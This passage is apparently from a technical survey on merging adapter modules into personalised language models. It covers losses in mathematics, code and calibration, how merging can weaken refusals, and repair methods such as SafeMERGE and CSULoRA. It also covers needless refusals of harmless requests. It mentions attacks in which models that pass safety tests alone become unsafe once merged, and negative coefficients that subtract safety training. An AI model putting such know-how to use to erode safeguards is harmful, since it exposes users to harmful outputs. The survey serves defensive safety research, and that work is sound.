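Plain addition lowered the mathematics score on GSM8K by 10.5 points (calculated from unrounded scores) and the code score on HumanEval by 18.3. Halving the deltas removed nearly all the loss in mathematics, but the code score still fell by 6.7 points. A developer who tested only mathematics would have concluded that the merge did no harm. The 6.7-point loss is less certain, however, because it amounts to 11 problems and each HumanEval score has a standard error of about 4 points.

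Reducing the deltas further, with a coefficient of 0.3, raised HumanEval to 59.8% but lowered GSM8K to 67.5%. The developer therefore has to test the coefficients that users will get.

The merged model's loss on GSM8K may come from faults the adapters already had, with little extra damage from interference. Tested alone, the mathematics adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. In a later run, the code adapter alone lowered it by 2.2. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss from the merge. However, changes in accuracy don't have to add up this way, and the later run used slightly different software.

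The unsuitable adapters made the damage look much worse. In a rerun, plain addition of the four sound adapters lowered the GSM8K score by 9.2 points. Replacing the code and medical adapters with the two rejected ones raised the loss to 21.7 points. Adding the near-zero adapter to the original four made almost no difference, while adding the Llama 3 adapter raised the loss to 32.7 points.

Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatch between base models. The experiment shows that this adapter caused the damage, but not why. The adapter's delta is nearly three times the size of the largest accepted adapter's, so it might also harm Llama 3. Testing the adapter on Llama 3 would separate the two explanations.

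The merging rules ranked similarly on GSM8K with Mistral, where two adapters passed. The base model scored 49.8%, plain addition 44.7% and addition with halved deltas 49.2%. The mathematics adapter alone scored 52.7%, better than any of the merges, so a developer who compared the merges only with the base model would have missed the best option.

The base-model and norm checks can't tell whether an adapter has learned the right thing.

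### Calibration

A model can keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 45% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

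*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured this for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to its chosen option, which may differ from how sure it sounds in words. Before instruction training, the models' calibration errors were between 0.02 and 0.07. Afterwards they were between 0.33 and 0.66, because the models had become far too confident while their accuracy had changed little.

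They then merged each instruction-trained model back towards its pre-trained parent. A coefficient λ of 0 gives the parent, and a λ of 1 gives the instruction-trained model. Their main method, spherical interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | Hard mathematics |
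|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.4, the merge was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had less than half the calibration error of the instruction-trained model. Hu and colleagues call this kind of result a "sweet spot". But instruction following fell by 36 points, which would be a serious loss in a personal assistant, since a user who asks for under fifty words expects a reply of that length. A λ of 0.9 looks better, with a fifth less calibration error and little loss elsewhere in the table except on a test of avoiding toxic text, where the score fell from 86.4 to 58.2.

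A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the model's logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu and colleagues object that it can't improve accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task. But it also leaves the model's top prediction unchanged, so it doesn't sacrifice instruction following in the same way.

These merges combine a model with its own parent, so they don't show how preference experts affect calibration, but they do show that accuracy alone can miss a large change. The study also tested coefficients above 1, which amplify the effect of instruction training. Instruction following fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. Preference adapters make smaller changes and may tolerate larger coefficients, but anyone using coefficients like the 2.5 in the Bone Soups example should test for a similar drop.

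### A test procedure

A developer can test the gain and the loss together:

1. Check each module's base model and delta norm, and confirm that the module changes the outputs.
2. Divide each user's choices into three sets: one to fit the coefficients, one to choose settings such as the merging rule, and one for the final test. Do the same with the ability benchmarks.
3. Score the base model and then each module alone, on the preference it should serve and on general abilities such as mathematics, code and following instructions. Include calibration.
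4. Score the merges with the coefficients that real users will get, including the most extreme ones.
5. Run the same tests on the base model with a well-written prompt and the user's own texts, and on a private adapter trained on the same choices. These can also lose ability, so it isn't enough to compare how much users like them.
6. Have a judge that gave none of the feedback compare the answers in both orders, and ask the users themselves to judge a sample. Report wins, losses and ties for each user as well as the average.

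Separate test data matters even when the search for merging coefficients is small. Aharon and colleagues tried four coefficients for each adapter on 200 GSM8K training problems. The search gave the mathematics adapter a coefficient of −0.5 and raised accuracy on those problems from 40.5% to 49.0%. The chosen merge scored 67.2% on the full test set, which was better than plain addition but worse than halving every delta, which needed no search.

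The tests also have to be large enough. If a personalised model wins 55% of decided comparisons, a 95% interval excludes an even split only after about 385 of them. At a win rate of 60%, about 100 are enough.

For benchmarks, the developer should compare the two models problem by problem. A fall of 6.7 points on HumanEval could mean that the merged model failed 12 problems the base model had solved and solved one the base model had failed, which would be hard to attribute to chance. It could also mean that 40 problems were lost and 29 gained, which could easily happen by chance.

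## Keeping safety behaviour when modules are combined

A personalised model can keep its ability to do arithmetic and still start answering requests that the base model would refuse. How likely this is depends on which weights produce the refusals.

In most libraries, the base model learned to refuse harmful requests before anyone trained a module. Every merge starts from those weights, so keeping the safety behaviour depends on how much the added deltas disturb them. In other libraries, one expert supplies the safety behaviour. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained a separate harmlessness module. The module's coefficient scales the behaviour, so a user who asks for more warmth and brevity may get less safety without asking for it.

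### A safety module at one-fifth strength

If a safety module is averaged equally with four modules for user tastes, its coefficient is 0.2 instead of the 1 it has when used alone, so it contributes a fifth of its delta. The refusal rate won't necessarily fall by the same proportion, because the model turns a graded internal signal into a choice between refusing and answering.

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(z). Without the safety module, z is −4 and the model refuses 2% of the time. A module that adds 8 to z raises this to 98%. At a coefficient of 0.2 the module adds only 1.6, and the refusal rate is 8%, well below the 21% expected if the gain in refusal rate shrank in proportion to the coefficient. A module that adds 20 performs almost the same when tested alone, at nearly 100%, but at 0.2 it gives a refusal rate of 50%. The example ignores the other four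 modules, which can raise or lower z.

A real five-way merge lost less safety than expected from the coefficient. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, used DPO to train five versions of Mistral 7B for different combinations of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness expert raised the score on SaladBench, a safety test, from 78.1 to 85.4. A weight average of all five experts scored 81.5, keeping nearly half of that gain. The other experts contributed, since the honesty expert alone scored 84.0.

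Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a much more lopsided result in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of the small model Gemma 3 1B to refuse adversarial requests and another to grade medical prompts for harm on a four-level scale, then merged the two with coefficients of 0.5.

| | Harm grading, accuracy | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
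|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Plain averaging reduced refusals by only 7 points but almost eliminated the grading skill. The two deltas were nearly perpendicular, so they didn't oppose each other. But the refusal expert had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading expert, and its delta was four to five times as large in every layer.

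The size of the refusal expert's training set explains only part of the result. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained that expert on 9,000 examples, the model made by plain averaging refused 58.8% of adversarial requests, compared with 77.0% for the new expert alone. Grading accuracy was still only 10.5%. Guessing would get about 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade.

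The opposite failure could occur in a personal library. If a developer trains a taste module for a long time and a safety module briefly, merging them with equal coefficients may leave the safety module with little influence.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

When a model's refusal behaviour comes from its base model, adding a module can damage that behaviour even if the module's training data contains nothing harmful. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B on four ordinary tasks. They gave the models harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

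| Training data | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.2% |
| Using software tools | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Code | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | 4.3% | 14.8% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 30.1% | 38.9% |

The effect depends on the model as well as the data. On HEx-PHI, the same medical conversations raised the rate only from 5.9% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.0% to 7.0% for Gemma 2B.

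In a later study, *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on school mathematics and on biomedical questions. The share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, another set of harmful requests, rose in every case, by between 6 and 23 percentage points. In contrast, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found that harmless data had inconsistent effects across datasets and training settings, so they added unsafe examples to their training data to get a reliable test. Dong and colleagues found that reward models, too, became worse at recognising safe answers when trained on users' choices.

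None of these adapters was trained on style preferences. A module for brevity might cut an important warning, and one for friendliness might make the model more willing to go along with a bad idea. Both effects seem plausible, and a developer can test for them with little effort before adding the module to a library.

### When the parts are safe

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. To address this, they used safety data when choosing the merging ratios, so that the ratios reflect safety as well as skill.

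Merges of models that all refuse harmful requests have mostly done better. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a side experiment that merged all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models. On average, the merges answered almost none of AdvBench's harmful requests. However, these requests were undisguised, and Farn and colleagues' results show that AdvBench can miss damage that HEx-PHI reveals.

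Yang and colleagues give broader evidence by comparing their own merging rule with a dozen others on two models. The original Llama 3 8B scored 91.2 on SaladBench, and its merges scored between 88.0 and 92.2. The original Mistral scored 78.1, and all of its merges scored higher. Every expert used in these merges scored close to its original model or above it.

These results are reasonably consistent in showing that a merge usually stays safe if it combines only a few modules and all of them are safe, and that one unsafe module can make it unsafe. But modules that pass safety tests individually can still be unsafe together. Suppose a base model has z = 4 and refuses 98% of the time, and each of three modules lowers z by 1.5. With any one module, the model still refuses 92% of the time, which might pass a test. With all three at full strength, z falls to −0.5 and the refusal rate to 38%. *When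 Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can also cause this deliberately, with models that pass safety tests alone but fail once merged.

### Averaging with the model before fine-tuning

Farn and colleagues' repair needs no safety data. The developer fine-tunes the aligned model and then averages the result with the original:

(1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

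For a LoRA adapter, this equals W + λΔ, so the repair lowers the adapter's coefficient. Farn and colleagues chose the values of λ that gave the best task performance, which were around 0.5 to 0.6. On the medical task, the share of harmful answers fell from 30.1% to 0.3% on AdvBench and from 38.9% to 4.1% on HEx-PHI.

Performance stayed the same or rose slightly on all four tasks. However, the medical score, which measured how similar an answer was to a reference text, rose only from 0.52 before training to 0.57 after, so it might not show a modest loss. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues abandoned the same measure because base and fine-tuned models got similar scores.

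Djuhera and colleagues tested a version of this repair with stricter measures and found that averaging with the original lowered task accuracy in all eight of their combinations of model and task, by between 0.8 and 11.3 points. The largest drop was for Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 65.7%, while unsafe answers fell only from 22.1% to 17.7%.

The averaging method also seems to matter. On the medical task, 24.3% of answers on HEx-PHI were still harmful after spherical interpolation, six times the share after straight-line averaging. This is surprising because the two methods produce nearly the same weights when the models are close together, as they did in Choudhary and colleagues' merges. Developers should therefore test the merged weights rather than rely on the method's name.

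The original model also has to be the aligned one. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity scores worsened as they merged instruction-trained models towards the pre-trained models they were built from.

### SafeMERGE: repairing selected layers

Turning down a whole adapter weakens the user's preferences along with the damage. SafeMERGE changes only some of the layers:

1. Train a second LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Between 100 and 2,500 examples are enough, and the developer can reuse this adapter for other tasks.
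2. For each adapted matrix, subtract the weights of the unaligned model from those of the aligned one. The difference, V, records what alignment training changed.
3. Compute CΔ, where Δ is the task adapter's delta and C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. This picks out the part of Δ that lies along V's main output directions.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ. If it is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace Δ with αΔ + (1 − α)Δₛ, where Δₛ comes from the safety adapter. Otherwise leave Δ alone.

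For example, let V have a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let Δ be the column (0.6, 0.8). Then CΔ is (0.6, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0.6. This is below a threshold of 0.7, so the method merges the layer. If Δ were (0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.8 and the method would leave the layer unchanged.

For Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for school mathematics, the repair cut unsafe answers on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original model's 11.3%, while accuracy in mathematics went from 78.2% to 78.5%. Across all eight combinations, the repaired models gave between 7.5% and 11.1% unsafe answers, and task accuracy never fell by more than about 0.4 points. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data came closest to these results, with 7.5% to 13.7% unsafe answers.

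The weak point is the test in step 4. V includes everything that separates the aligned model from the unaligned one, and much of that is ordinary instruction following. A low similarity shows that an adapter changes the model in a new direction, which could be harmless. A module for an unusual writing style might therefore fail the test, and the repair would then weaken the module's effect.

### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of replacing

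CSULoRA corrects a finished adapter by formula, without a second adapter or a threshold. It uses the same difference V and makes the smallest change to the delta that balances closeness to the original against a penalty on the suspect parts. For each adapted matrix:

1. Find the main input directions and the main output directions of V, enough to cover 95% of its squared size.
2. Split the adapter's delta into four parts: one that uses both sets of directions, one that uses only the input directions, one that uses only the output directions, and one that uses neither.
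3. Let E be the squared size of each part. Keep the part that uses both sets in full, and multiply each of the others by 1/(1 + q), where

   q = E of this part / (E of the part that uses both + 0.05 × total E)

4. Use SVD to bring the result back to the adapter's original rank.

If the squared sizes are 4 for both, 1 for input only, 1 for output only and 4 for neither, the denominator is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The input-only and output-only parts each keep 82% of their strength, and the part that uses neither keeps 53%. If the squared sizes were 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 8, the last part would keep only 11%. Step 3 never removes a part completely, because q can't exceed 20.

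Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on adapters trained with 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They compared it with several other repairs, including RESTA, which adds a safety delta to the whole model, and SafeLoRA, which projects the adapter onto V's directions. They also compared it with SaLoRA, in which Li, Si and colleagues build a fixed safety module into the model before training the adapter. The table shows harmful answers on AdvBench and instruction following on IFEval.

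| | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

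On Llama, CSULoRA lowered the instruction-following score by 3.8 points, which was 40% of the gain from fine-tuning. On Gemma it didn't lower the score. The harm figures count any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase as harmful, so they don't measure how harmful the answers were. SafeLoRA settings may not carry over between models, since the same settings failed completely on one model and worked well on the other.

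Both CSULoRA and SafeMERGE repair one adapter at a time, and neither is easy to use with a library of modules. CSULoRA's shrinkage depends on the proportions of the delta, so correcting each module and then adding them gives a different result from adding them and correcting the sum. The sum is closer to what the user will get, but the developer must repeat the correction for every set of coefficients. With SafeMERGE, a layer could cross the threshold as a user moves a slider, and the model would change abruptly.

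### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues treat safety as one of three aims and ask whether merging balances them better than training one model on mixed data. Their method, RESM, uses SVD to split each expert's delta into directions and makes the directions of different experts perpendicular. In each layer, it then weights each expert by its share of unusually large changes and adjusts how many directions to keep.

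The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. OR-Bench tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, and higher is better throughout.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Harmlessness expert | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Best training on mixed data | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

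Yang and colleagues average the last two columns into one harmlessness score, which rises by 34.7% in relative terms. All of that gain comes from the merged model refusing fewer harmless requests. On SaladBench, it was slightly less safe than the original and scored 2.2 points below the model trained on mixed data. On Mistral, RESM raised both scores, SaladBench from 78.1 to 84.3 and OR-Bench from 74.7 to 80.3, but lost 0.7 points in honesty.

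Successful attacks and needless refusals should be reported in separate columns because a repair can easily reduce one while increasing the other. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, measured this on Llama 2 7B. One method, which changes how the model picks its tokens, cut the success rate of known attacks from 24% to 2% but raised refusals of harmless requests on one test from 8% to 81%. Their own method merges two patches, one to strengthen refusals and one to reduce needless ones, and keeps the most important weights of each apart. It reduced successful attacks to 7.3% and needless refusals to 3.3%, with no loss of general ability.

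Benchmarks of knowledge or instruction following won't reveal needless refusals, but users will notice them at once when the model stops answering their questions about medication or security.

### Which behaviours users may change

Some limits are choices about policy, and no merging method can settle them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed three tiers:

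- States, or bodies such as the European Union, set restrictions that nobody can switch off.
- The provider adds its own restrictions or requirements.
- Users adjust the model within what remains.

Kirk and colleagues also distinguish personalising a model's style, its knowledge of the user and its values. Most of the modules described so far change style. Personalising values is harder, because a model that adopts a user's ideology may reinforce their biases and, across millions of users, contribute to polarisation. Kirk and colleagues also warn of dependence and profiling. They weigh these risks against greater usefulness, more control for the user, and better service for groups that a standard model represents poorly.

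One objection to fixed limits is that they can impose a small group's tastes in the name of safety, for instance by treating swearing or dark humour as harm. Kirk and colleagues themselves complain that providers prescribe definitions of subjective values and rely on a small group of raters, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one dataset they cite, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the judgements.

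A single refusal policy also fails people with legitimate needs. In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vaccine researcher whose question about a virus would be risky coming from a member of the public. They propose that providers keep separate modules for sensitive fields and add them together for professionals whose credentials they have checked. Users never hold the modules. But when Tan and colleagues relaxed refusals on cybersecurity in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's refusal rate for general harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 85%.

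This argument supports limits that vary with a person's authorisation, which fits within the provider's tier, but not limits that vary with their preferences. The distinction matters because many methods for finding a user's mixture infer coefficients from choices. If a user keeps picking the answer that complies, the system will lower the weight of a harmlessness expert, although the user never asked for that. If coefficients can be negative, the weight could fall below zero, and the merge would then subtract the safety training.

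A sensible division would let users change tone, length, vocabulary and the amount of explanation, while the provider prevents them from changing refusals. Warnings fall in between, because someone who wants short answers can reasonably drop a routine reminder to consult a doctor but probably still wants to know that two medicines are dangerous together.

### Enforcing the limits in a mixture

The simplest protection is to keep safety behaviour in the base model rather than in the module library, so that no user's coefficient scales it. The developer then has to control only the disturbance from other modules. Methods like SaLoRA aim to limit this disturbance during training, but SaLoRA's results on Gemma show that such methods may not work. A filter outside the model, which checks requests before the model receives them, doesn't depend on the merge. Zhao and colleagues describe several such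 detectors. However, these filters can't check the answer, and a personalised model might give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

If safety behaviour is in its own module, the developer can set a minimum coefficient for it. In a weighted average, this leaves less weight for the other modules. With a minimum of 0.5 in a five-way mixture, the four taste modules get 0.125 each instead of 0.2. Adding deltas avoids this trade-off, so the safety module's coefficient can stay at 1 for every user, which in effect makes the module part of the base model.

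A minimum coefficient doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the earlier example, the model has z = −4 and the safety module adds 8. If a friendliness module subtracts 3, z is 1 with both modules at full strength, and the model refuses 73% of harmful requests. If the user then doubles the friendliness coefficient, z falls to −2 and the refusal rate to 12%, although the safety coefficient hasn't changed. The developer also needs an upper limit on the other modules, and should take the size of their deltas into account. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling deltas to equal size before merging, but they haven't tested it.

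Only testing the mixtures can show whether such limits work, and there are too many to test them all. If coefficients move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, six experts allow 3,003 mixtures and 29 experts allow about 473 million. A developer can start with the extremes that the sliders allow, the mixtures that users already have, and a random sample of the rest. The developer could then use the quadratic formulas from MAP to predict which mixtures give harmful answers most often, and test those directly. These predictions are only a guide, because refusals can drop sharply over a small range of coefficients.

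Each test should include both direct and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even a model that gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 requests could give them to about 0.6% of similar requests.

The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the library changes, since new modules can lower harmlessness even if they are unrelated to refusing, as Liang and colleagues found. If a user's mixture fails, the developer can reduce the weight of the taste modules until it passes, and should tell the user that the model will follow their preferences less closely.
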